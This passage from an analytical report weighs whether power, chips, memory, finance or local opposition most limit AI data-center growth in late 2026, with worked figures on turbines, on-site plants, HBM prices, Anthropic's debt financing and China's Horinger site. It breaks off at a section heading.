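The big turbine makers have responded cautiously to the new demand. GE Vernova plans to raise production to 24 GW a year, which would only return it to its 2007 to 2016 level. It shipped more than 60 GW in 2001, shortly before the dot-com crash wiped out its orders, and the market collapsed again after 2016. Four Western companies make most of the blades, and they would lose the most if they expanded for an AI boom that then ended. According to Holbrook and colleagues, by September 2026 the earliest delivery dates for new turbines were after 2030.

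Makers of engines and fuel cells have been quicker to expand. Engines need far less of the special alloys used in turbine blades, and data centers face less competition for engines because utilities seldom want them. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to almost three times the 2024 level. INNIO, an Austrian manufacturer, expects to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. This expansion is the best evidence for Epoch AI's view, because companies that sold little to data centers before are now adding factory capacity to supply them.

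Developers have also started to resell places in the queue for turbines. In one sale, the buyer paid 16% more than the factory price (46% more with all costs included) for delivery within a couple of years. A lab can easily afford that premium, but the sale only moves a turbine from one project to another.

An on-site plant has to be considerably larger than the computing it supplies. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 1.4 GW of IT power and 2.3 GW of engines:

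2.3 ÷ 1.4 = 1.64

Peak PUE accounts for a factor of 1.4 to 1.5, and spare engines add 10 to 17%. At the engine prices in the table, 1.64 GW of engines would cost $2.8 to $3.3 billion. Holbrook and colleagues now estimate that a typical plant for 1 GW of IT power costs about $5 billion. At that rate, a plant for a campus with Abilene's 824 MW would cost about $4 billion, roughly a tenth of the cost of the campus.

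### Why lower uptime targets matter

An isolated plant needs spare engines because it can't draw power from other plants when something breaks. Pandey and colleagues describe a 200 MW site with 26 engines of 11 MW each. Normally 23 of them run at about 80% of full power. If one fails, the others raise their output slightly, and three more are available for maintenance or emergencies. With very large turbines, losing one machine removes so much power that the owner might need a second power plant.

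The US grid has supplied power 99.93% of the time on average over the past decade, or all but about six hours a year. Operators of traditional data centers wanted 99.999%, or about five minutes of outage a year, and reached it by adding batteries and enough diesel generators to run the whole site. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, matching that reliability with an on-site plant would be prohibitively expensive.

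AI companies have found that they can accept less reliable power. Large training clusters already stop often because chips fail, so an occasional power failure matters less to them than to a bank. Meta builds many of its own AI data centers without backup generators and aims for only 99% uptime, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year. Leaving out the generators saves around $1 million per megawatt, or $1 billion for a gigawatt. Labs now accept more downtime for inference as well, although users notice when a chatbot stops working.

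Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think customers have become more lenient partly because they have no alternative. If so, the lower targets are a response to scarce power as well as a way to save money. Some of the change would probably have happened even if power were plentiful. Microsoft, for example, left out on-site generation and backup batteries for the AI chips at its Fairwater site in Atlanta because it judged the local grid reliable enough.

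### Permits, pipelines and electrical stability

A lab that has bought its generators still needs permission to run them. US regulators look at a plant's potential to emit, meaning the tons of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full power all year. A plant with simple gas turbines needs a full federal review if the figure is above 250 tons. Holbrook and colleagues work through a plant of 250 MW with good pollution controls that releases 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour:

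250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g = 219 metric tons, or 241 US tons

That is just under the limit, so a 1 GW plant of the same kind would emit almost four times the limit. In Dallas and Houston, where the air already fails federal ozone standards, the limit is 25 tons, which such a plant would reach at about 26 MW. The full review involves modeling the effect on local air, usually a year of monitoring data, and at least 30 days of public comment. The law gives regulators a year to decide once an application is complete.

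Developers can get around air-permit obstacles by choosing where they build or which technology they use. SpaceXAI put the power plant for its second Memphis data center just across the border in Mississippi, where the turbines could run as temporary equipment for up to 12 months without an air permit. A federal court is now hearing a challenge to that exemption. Fuel cells release far less nitrogen oxide than turbines, and Texas authorized a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in less than four weeks for a fee of $900. The permit doesn't show that the project has a customer, a gas supply or funding.

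The United States has plenty of natural gas, but a site also needs a pipeline with spare capacity. In Louisiana, a 13-mile line for power plants that will supply a Meta campus over the grid will take 19 months from federal application to first gas. In Texas, a developer can build its own line with only state approval, but a single landowner who refuses access can force a private pipeline to reroute. The Nexus Hubbard campus has contracted for enough gas to run about 750 MW of engines, while its pending air permit covers 5,230 MW. At the New Mexico Stargate campus, the pipeline missed its August 2026 start date.

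AI training also strains generators, because thousands of chips start and stop work together. At xAI's first Memphis site, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and swings like these wear out turbine shafts. The company added 150 MW of batteries to smooth them. On the grid, the spinning mass of many other generators absorbs much of the change in demand.

Developers have solved each of these problems somewhere, but the problems make on-site power slower to build than the delivery times in the table suggest. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) lists permits and the limited flexibility of supplemental power among the main obstacles to new capacity, along with interconnection and transmission. Spending more money can speed up permitting only to a limited extent.

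### Power without gas

Solar panels with batteries need no fuel or pipelines and avoid most air permits. Crusoe, the developer of Abilene, and the battery company Redwood Materials have run a small data center this way in Sparks, Nevada, since June 2025. It has 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months.

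If the panels produce a fifth of their nameplate capacity on average, 12 MW of them can support about 2.4 MW around the clock. A 1 GW site in the same proportions would need about 5 GW of panels and 26 GWh of batteries. Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against new data centers, argues that there isn't enough room on site for this. Lack of space is a real obstacle near cities, but less so in the desert.

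At a site cut off from the grid, a short circuit may also fail to trip ordinary circuit breakers if the power comes from batteries and solar panels. An engine or turbine sends out five to ten times its normal current during a short circuit, which is enough to trip the breakers, but the electronics that connect batteries and solar panels allow at most about twice the normal current. Operators can fix this by adding spinning machines, at extra cost. For now, batteries mostly support gas plants. The finance chief of Liberty Energy, which builds on-site plants, said in July 2026 that its data-center clients install about half as much battery power as gas power.

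Nuclear power will add little before the end of the decade. At the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues expected no significant new supply from it for about three years. In 2024 Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, announced that it would restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island for Microsoft by 2028, but few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. Amazon has a 20-year contract for 1,200 MW next to the working Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, but won't receive the full amount until 2032. The plant already supplies the grid, so the contract secures power for Amazon without adding to the total supply. Most new reactors won't be running until the 2030s. Data centers in orbit, where solar panels can stay in sunlight almost all the time, are at an earlier stage. Google announced in November 2025 that it would launch two test satellites by early 2027, so gigawatts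 of computing in space before 2030 seem very unlikely.

### Data centers that cut their use at peak times

A data center that agrees to use less electricity when supply is tightest may not need a new power plant. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University (2025) estimated how much new demand existing plants could meet this way. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regions that together cover 95% of US peak demand.

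For each region they took the highest demand recorded in summer and in winter, on the assumption that planners had prepared for that much. They then added an imaginary new user that draws the same power every hour. Whenever the total went above the old peak, the new user had to cut its draw by the difference. The curtailment rate is the energy lost this way in a year as a share of what the new user could have consumed:

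curtailment rate = sum of all hourly cuts ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

Finally, they looked for the size of new load at which the rate averaged 0.25%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% over the nine years.

| Curtailment rate | New load the regions could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
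| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

At a curtailment rate of 0.5%, a data center would lose as much energy in a year as it would in 44 hours of complete shutdown. In nearly 90% of the affected hours, it could keep at least half its power. For an operator that earns $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, 0.5% of revenue is $50 to $60 million per gigawatt, far less than a year's delay would cost. Since the average cut lasts about two hours, a site with four-hour batteries could get through many of them without slowing its chips.

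The 98 GW is close to the 100 GW that Ostrovsky estimates US AI data centers could need by 2030 if growth continues. But Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate. It leaves out limits on how fast plants can raise their output. It also leaves out transmission, so a region with spare power plants may still lack the lines to reach a particular site. Factories, electric heating and inflexible data centers will also use some of the spare capacity. The estimate is more useful as evidence that peak demand causes much of the shortage than as a count of the data centers the grid could accept now.

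Norris and colleagues found that PJM has room for 18 GW of new flexible demand at a curtailment rate of 0.5%. Lowering PJM's peak by 4.4%, or about 7.3 GW, would eliminate the shortfall in its 2028/29 capacity auction. If that much of the expected data-center demand could reliably switch off at the peak, PJM would meet its target without another power plant.

Few data centers have offered this so far, partly because utilities have usually rewarded flexible customers with a discount on electricity, which matters little to a company that spends most of its money on chips. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, proposes offering faster connection instead. Texas has begun to do this. Under rules in force since July 2026, its main grid operator can connect a large user at full size if the user lets the operator reduce its power use when lines are overloaded. The restriction ends when new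 lines are ready.

Google has already reduced non-urgent computing when grids were under stress in Oregon, Nebraska, the Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. Since the Duke study, it has signed agreements to do this with the utilities Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, according to Duke's Nicholas Institute. In Texas, regulators have approved two data centers next to existing power plants on the condition that they cut their use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of being told to. But postponing a non-urgent task is easier than slowing a frontier training run, or a chatbot that millions of people are using on a hot afternoon. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think flexibility could free tens of gigawatts, but they expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to keep adoption slow in the near term.

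### Training across many sites

Some sites can't grow because the local grid or power plant is too small. The largest US power plant can produce about 7 GW, while the biggest training runs could need 10 GW by the end of the decade. A lab could get around this limit by training one model across several data centers linked by fiber-optic cable.

In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI outline a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would need a little over 0.8 GW on average, less than Abilene has today. They expect labs to build campuses of several gigawatts first and to spread training out only later.

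Spreading a project across several sites makes it less dependent on the power available in any one place. A lab could put each site where a utility has spare capacity, and a delay at one would hold up only part of the project. This doesn't reduce the total power the lab needs, so it would do little about a shortage that affected every region at once. It works best with flexible load or on-site generation, because a dozen medium-sized plants are easier to supply with gas and permits than one very large plant.

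### What companies have ordered and built

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that on-site plants will power well over half of new US data centers from 2028, which would require a huge increase from today. They expect developers to need more than 50 GW of equipment a year by 2029. Holbrook and colleagues count only about 3 GW of IT power that will run on such plants at the end of 2026, compared with the 21 GW of data-center capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add this year.

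Orders are much larger. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power equipment for AI, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026 alone. At the Shackelford ratio of 1.64, this would supply about 46 GW of IT power. Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Google, which had been the most reluctant of the big companies, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at a campus in Texas. Orders can fail or run late, however. Turbines from failed projects have been resold, and several Stargate sites have already had delays with on-site gas. All of these counts come from SemiAnalysis, so they need the same caution as its forecasts.

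The cost also limits who can take part. Getting a place on the grid used to require a few million dollars at most, while an on-site plant needs billions up front. Lenders want to see a long contract with a reliable customer before they lend. Customers want a believable schedule before they sign, and a developer can't offer one without paying deposits on the equipment. The companies that have solved this circular problem are rich or have rich partners. SpaceXAI built its own plant, Google is backing Anthropic's Texas campus, and OpenAI relies on Oracle's contracts. The objection is weaker for frontier labs because they are among the customers that lenders and suppliers most want. It is a serious problem for universities, start-ups and smaller cloud companies, which may find that the leading labs have already taken the equipment.

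Banks and energy specialists remain less optimistic than Epoch AI. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs warning that the grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck. That warning is compatible with most of the evidence for on-site power, since developers wouldn't pay for their own plants if the grid could serve them in time. The two sides disagree about whether alternatives to the grid can grow fast enough to keep total computing on its current path.

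Power supplies look more adequate for the next few years than for the 2030s. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) starts from a projection that US AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. Another tenfold increase by 2035 would bring them to 500 GW, which would take more electricity than all US customers buy today. Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, argues that companies need to invest much more in energy now if they want to keep growing after 2030. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, however, the additional 450 GW would cost about $15 trillion, so money might well limit the labs before power does.

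## The case that chips or money run short before power

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and AMD, told investors on October 15, 2026 that it couldn't make enough AI chips to meet demand. Some investors had begun to doubt that its customers could find the electricity or the money to use that many chips. TSMC said it had reviewed its customers' finances, had sent teams to check on power and construction in the United States, and still expected demand to exceed supply. It thinks supply will be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026).

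If TSMC is right, extra power plants would add little to the world's total computing over the next year or so, because there would be no extra chips to power. The company has an interest in reassuring investors, and Asian chip shares were falling that day. But it also pays for its factories and would lose a great deal of money if they sat empty. It spent $40.9 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2025, and TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) raised the 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

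### Processors, memory and packaging

An AI chip of the kind Nvidia sells combines a processor with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which keeps data close enough to the processor for it to work at full speed. A step called advanced packaging joins the parts. The number of finished chips is therefore

the smallest of: processors made, memory stacks made ÷ stacks per chip, or chips that factories can package

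Memory is the best-documented shortage. SK Hynix, a large South Korean memory maker, had requests for more than twice as much HBM as it could ship in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term contracts already cover more than half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Including the deals it is still negotiating, SK Hynix expects to sell everything it can make through 2029.

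Requests probably overstate the gap, since buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need. SK Hynix also gains when customers believe memory will stay scarce. On the day the company listed its shares on Nasdaq, its chief executive predicted that 2027 would be the worst year for the memory shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).

Prices are better evidence. HBM is a type of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. The research firm Counterpoint found that worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The average price therefore rose by a factor of

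4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5

Part of the price increase may come from a shift toward more expensive kinds of memory. But a more than fourfold increase that brings only 4% more output is a strong sign that memory makers can't expand quickly. Nvidia has also cut the memory speed it requires for its Vera Rubin systems by 13%, according to Nexithon Technologies, so that more of the available memory would qualify.

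Outsiders know less about packaging. TSMC plans to spend 10 to 20% of its 2026 budget on packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items, but it doesn't give a figure for packaging alone. Packages are also getting larger, so a factory may turn out fewer of them. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

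### Why a chip plant is slower to add than on-site power

TSMC says that developing a new generation of chips, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. It can increase output of today's chips sooner by building another plant for a process it already runs. The building for its second Arizona plant was complete by January 2026, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but volume production will start only in the third quarter of 2027. Installing the machines and getting them to work together takes most of the time in between.

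Developers can add on-site power in stages. A crew can have one gas engine running while the next is on its way, but a chip plant sells nothing until the whole production line works. Developers also have more alternatives for power than for chips. When turbines are late, they can buy engines or fuel cells, or rent generating equipment as xAI did in Memphis. There is no rental market for chip plants, and TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, says nearly every AI company works with TSMC.

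The gap in delivery times is smaller than the figure of five to seven years suggests. In October TSMC announced another plant in Tainan, Taiwan, for its 3-nanometer process, with production due in the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, about as long as developers were waiting for new gas engines at the end of 2025. But TSMC can add capacity this quickly only for a proven process, and the supply of chipmaking machines is tight.

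TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only 5 to 9% a year. AI chip production has grown much faster, partly by taking factory space from other products. For example, TSMC converts machines from its older 5-nanometer process to 3-nanometer production. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, grew from 55% of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 32% to 21%. Some of that shift reflects prices and the phone market, but it also means there is less smartphone capacity left to convert to AI chips.

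Customers now discuss their needs with TSMC at least two to three years in advance, so a lab that discovers in December 2026 that it is short of chips may have to wait until 2029 unless another customer gives up its place. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, reports that he expects processors and memory to limit AI by 2030 and thinks the United States can add 20 GW of power a year without much trouble. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis's forecast of a grid shortage, because the firm expects on-site power plants to fill the gap.

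### Whether lenders will keep paying

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The Information combines this with a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of data-center demand by 2030 to get a total of nearly $7 trillion, and calls capital the primary bottleneck. Until recently, the largest US cloud companies could cover their building costs with the cash their businesses brought in. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed that cash in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money.

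A lab has much less cash than these companies, so it is a better test of whether outsiders will lend. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan.

About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than 1 GW of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Investors led by Apollo, a large asset manager, lend the money to a company created for this one deal. That company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the loans. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they always have chips to claim if something goes wrong.

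The chipmaker Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs are installed, protects $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and then has to cover most of any remaining loss. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion is unprotected and pays 8.5%. Its lenders are also repaid last, so Broadcom's protection explains only part of the difference in rates.

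Developers at five sites have separately borrowed $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the loss if Fluidstack fails to pay. Developers who already controlled land with a large power connection had something scarce to offer, which suggests that money was easier to find than a powered site.

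Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. Investors arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue took off, and by May 2026 it was running at more than $47 billion a year. But Broadcom protects 87% of the chip debt, so the deal says less about labs without a rich supplier behind them. The backers also call it the first step toward more than 20 GW by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, chips for 20 GW would need up to

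20 × $34.5 billion = $690 billion

or about 14 times everything Epoch AI found for Anthropic. Nobody yet knows whether lenders will go that far.

The Bank of England is more worried, and warned in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* that AI companies were relying more on debt and becoming more closely tied to one another, so a sharp fall in their value could cause losses for lenders and put the wider financial system at risk. Anthropic's deals are an example of such ties, since Broadcom and Google guarantee payments on projects they profit from. If demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom could lose chip sales and have to cover Anthropic's debt at the same time.

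Epoch AI and the Bank could both be right, because lenders can lend freely for years and then stop within weeks. A shortage of money could hit most labs at once, unlike a shortage of chips or power, which builds up slowly and lasts for years.

### China has the electricity but not the chips

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China plans to add another 1,500 GW of capacity by 2030. Two-thirds of that should come from renewable sources, which can be counted on for much less than their rated capacity at peak times. The other 500 GW would be more than ten times the 44 GW that, by a rough estimate, all the world's AI data centers could draw in late 2026.

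OpenAI has warned that this "electron gap" threatens the American lead in AI, and Elon Musk has predicted that China will have far more computing power than the rest of the world. If electricity were the main limit everywhere, China should already have some of the largest AI data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of the country's biggest, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia.

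They counted the buildings' cooling units in satellite photographs and worked out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Blurred fans and water vapor showed which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside, assuming four months between sale and installation. By August 2026, three buildings were running, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.

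A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, so Horinger has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million, so Horinger has 7% as much, or between 3% and 13% given the range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's IT power at 170 MW, against 1,246 MW at Colossus 2. This makes it possible to split the gap into two parts:

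7.3 times the power × 1.9 times the computing per megawatt ≈ 14 times the computing

Most of the difference therefore comes from how much power each site uses. Huawei's sales suggest that the cause is not a shortage of electricity in Inner Mongolia, though the difference alone could point to one. By March 2026 Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. Together they would have less computing capacity than Colossus 2. At Horinger's rate of power use, they would need about 1.4 GW of IT power, while China's power plants produce an average of 1,210 GW. Even with a generous allowance for cooling, the chips would use less than 0.2% of the country's electricity.

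Huawei's customers are also waiting for chips. DeepSeek, an AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia planned to reach gigawatt scale, but the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make, according to TechNode (2026). Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. At Horinger, one building looked nearly complete in February 2025 but wasn't fully running until May 2026. It was also waiting for cooling towers, so a lack of chips may not have been the only reason for the delay.

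### What export controls do to the comparison

China is short of chips partly because the United States restricts which chips and chipmaking machines it can buy. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they say export controls block its best ways to catch up. Memory is the tightest limit for now. But Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it could get from Chinese makers in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its processors are also weaker.

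The comparison with China therefore shows that plentiful electricity can't make up for a lack of chips, but not what would limit a country that could buy as many chips as it wanted. The United States is much closer to that position. If Washington relaxed its export controls, China's spare power might become a large advantage. The Trump administration took a step in that direction in December 2025, when it announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the decision rested partly on a mistaken belief that Huawei was catching up.

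Chinese labs also use chips outside China, so counting only the country's own data centers understates the computing its labs can use. They could rent computing in other countries to run models on Nvidia chips without importing any. Members of Congress have sought to bring this remote use under export controls through bills such as the Remote Access Security Act. A Chinese lab that lost access to chips abroad would have to compete for Huawei's limited supply at home, and more power plants in China wouldn't help it much.

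### Which input is short in late 2026

The best-known American case of idle equipment, Microsoft's chips without powered buildings, is now a year old. If many companies still had chips in storage because they lacked power, they would probably be cutting their orders. Wei said in October that customers were still asking for more and that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). This is only moderate evidence, because a company may order chips now for a site that won't have power until 2028.

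Price increases suggest that memory is the scarcest input. DRAM costs about 4.5 times what it did a year earlier, while wholesale electricity on the PJM grid rose 76% and one buyer paid 16% over the factory price to get a turbine sooner. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because PJM caps the price in its capacity auctions. TSMC also charges less than it could, so a shortage of processors lengthens the queue more than it raises the price. Borrowed money carries the smallest premium, if lenders will accept 8.5% interest on unprotected debt to a lab with a short track record.

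Another way to find the limit is to look at companies that have most of what they need and ask what they still lack.

| Company | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, late 2025 | Money and chips | Finished buildings with power |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Money and fast-growing sales | Chips that are already running |
| SpaceX, 2026 | Money and the largest AI data center | Probably enough chips for its plans |
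| DeepSeek, 2026 | A site planned for about a gigawatt | Huawei's chips |
| Smaller cloud companies | Customers | Capital, and often a guarantor |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2026 that rapid growth had greatly increased the company's need for computing power, according to a New York Times report that Parekh quotes in *AI*. Anthropic now uses both of SpaceX's Memphis sites, where the chips were already installed and powered, so its case doesn't show whether chips or power were harder to get. SpaceX is a clearer case. It and Tesla have started a project called TeraFab to make their own chips, which suggests they don't expect to be able to buy as many as they want.

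This evidence suggests that chips, especially memory, limit the world's total computing in late 2026. Power is the limit in places such as Northern Virginia, and money is the limit mainly for smaller companies. A leading lab has more room to grow than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a lab can still grow by outbidding other users, though the labs can't all do this forever.

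Power could become the tighter limit within two years. TSMC's new plants in Arizona and Tainan should be producing by mid-2028, just as PJM enters a year for which it is 6.8 GW short of its target. If SK Hynix is right that memory will stay scarce until 2030, the memory and power shortages will overlap. They also make each other worse, because a lab that responds to a power shortage by buying more efficient chips competes with everyone else for scarce memory and factory space.

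## Why communities oppose data centers and how they stop them

A lab that has money, chips and electricity still needs a town or county that will let it build. A UMass Amherst poll published earlier in 2026 found that only 11% of Americans would support an AI data center in their own community (Whalen, *Voters across the country reject data centers*, 2026). In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The exit poll asked about both together, so it doesn't show how many voters were influenced by data centers in particular.

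### What residents object to

Whalen describes resistance to data centers in both Republican and Democratic cities over energy costs, pollution, water, noise and the loss of farmland. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the first statewide moratorium, citing utility bills, water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). NY Renews (2026), a coalition that campaigns in the state, says data centers also threaten jobs and do little for working people.

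Water matters most in dry places and small towns. Cooling towers get rid of heat by evaporating water, so they need a constant supply. Closed-loop systems reuse the same water and need much less, but they usually use more electricity. Independence County, Arkansas, has halted data centers through 2031 because of limits on its water supply, although nobody had proposed one there (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

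On-site power plants avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they release exhaust close to people's homes. Even with good pollution controls, a large gas plant can release hundreds of tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Cooling fans and generators also make noise day and night. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) links November's local votes to anger over bills and pollution, and to a fight that Black environmental organizers have led for years.

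Residents also object to secrecy and tax breaks. Some developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so the public may not learn until late who is building and on what terms. Many states exempt servers from sales tax, a large tax break because chips are most of the cost of an AI data center. A 5% tax on the roughly $20 billion of chips in a 1 GW site would raise $1 billion. Governor Hochul plans to seek repeal of New York's exemption for large data centers, according to Quartz (2026).

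### How a data center affects household bills

Data centers can raise household bills by making power plants scarcer or by making the grid more expensive. In PJM's auctions, utilities buy capacity for homes and data centers at the same price, so extra demand from data centers raises the price for everyone. An average US household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or 1.2 kW on average. If it draws twice that at the grid's peak, its share of the capacity bill is

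at the 2024/25 price: 0.0024 MW × $28.92 × 365 = $25 a year

at the 2028/29 price: 0.0024 MW × $325 × 365 = $285 a year

Data centers didn't cause all of this $260 increase, because PJM also raised its reserve target and gave some kinds of power plant less credit.

The cost of the grid can move bills in either direction. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 10 million MWh. A data center then adds 2 million MWh of demand:

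before: $1 billion ÷ 10 million MWh = $100 per MWh

if existing lines can serve it: $1 billion ÷ 12 million MWh ≈ $83 per MWh

if it needs $300 million a year of new equipment: $1.3 billion ÷ 12 million MWh ≈ $108 per MWh

In this example, other customers gain if the new equipment costs less than $200 million a year and lose if it costs more. A data center that cuts its use at peak times is more likely to leave them better off. Wholesale prices rose less in Texas than in PJM, which is only weak evidence that data centers needn't raise bills, because the two also differ in fuel, weather and market rules.

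Households also face the risk that a utility will build for a data center that closes early or never opens, then recover the cost from its other customers for decades. Regulators try to prevent this with special tariffs for large users, which put data centers in their own rate class so that the utility can charge them for the equipment they need. These tariffs can also require a deposit, a minimum payment even if the data center uses less power than it reserved, and a fee for leaving early.

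New Jersey passed a law in July 2026 that creates a separate rate-setting process for data centers. Two companion laws require new state approval for some transmission projects and end a bonus that utilities earn for belonging to PJM, the regional grid, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a press release from campaigners who want New York to do the same. These laws can shift the cost of power lines onto data centers. They have less effect on capacity prices, because New Jersey households pay PJM's auction price however the state divides its other costs.

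Congress has tried to push other states in this direction. The House passed a bill by a wide margin that would require state regulators to consider making data centers pay for the electricity they use (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). A Senate Democrat blocked the House bill in September because it didn't go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*, 2026). On September 30, Sivak and Merino reported that the Ratepayer Protection Act had failed to pass the Senate (*Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill*, 2026).

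### The case for building

Governor Janet Mills of Maine stated the supporters' case most clearly, although she also favored a pause. In April 2026, she vetoed a statewide moratorium because it would have stopped a $550 million data center in Jay, a town that lost its paper mill in 2023. She wrote in her veto message (State of Maine, 2026) that the project would bring more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 well-paid permanent jobs and substantial property tax revenue. It would also reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, which she thought would avoid much of the harm that worried legislators.

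The developer promised as many as 1,000 construction jobs and 150 permanent ones, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. Each permanent job would take $3.7 to $5.5 million of investment, depending on whether there are 150 or 100 of them, so residents are right that data centers create few lasting jobs for their cost. But 100 jobs matter in a town that has lost its main employer. Tax revenue is a stronger argument for data centers. A data center full of expensive equipment can bring in a lot of property tax while adding few people who need schools and roads, unless the town waives most of the tax to attract it.

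Business groups worry that blocking data centers will drive investment elsewhere. The Maine State Chamber of Commerce asked for the veto, and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026) quotes one of the association's managers as saying that Ohio shouldn't "slam the door" on major technology investment. She also said the public's frustration had real causes.

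Seth Berry, who runs the Maine campaign group Our Power, called the concern for Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse", according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). Part of the dispute is that Jay would collect the property tax, while customers across the region could share the cost of new power plants and lines. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, which would collect the local taxes.

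### The legal means

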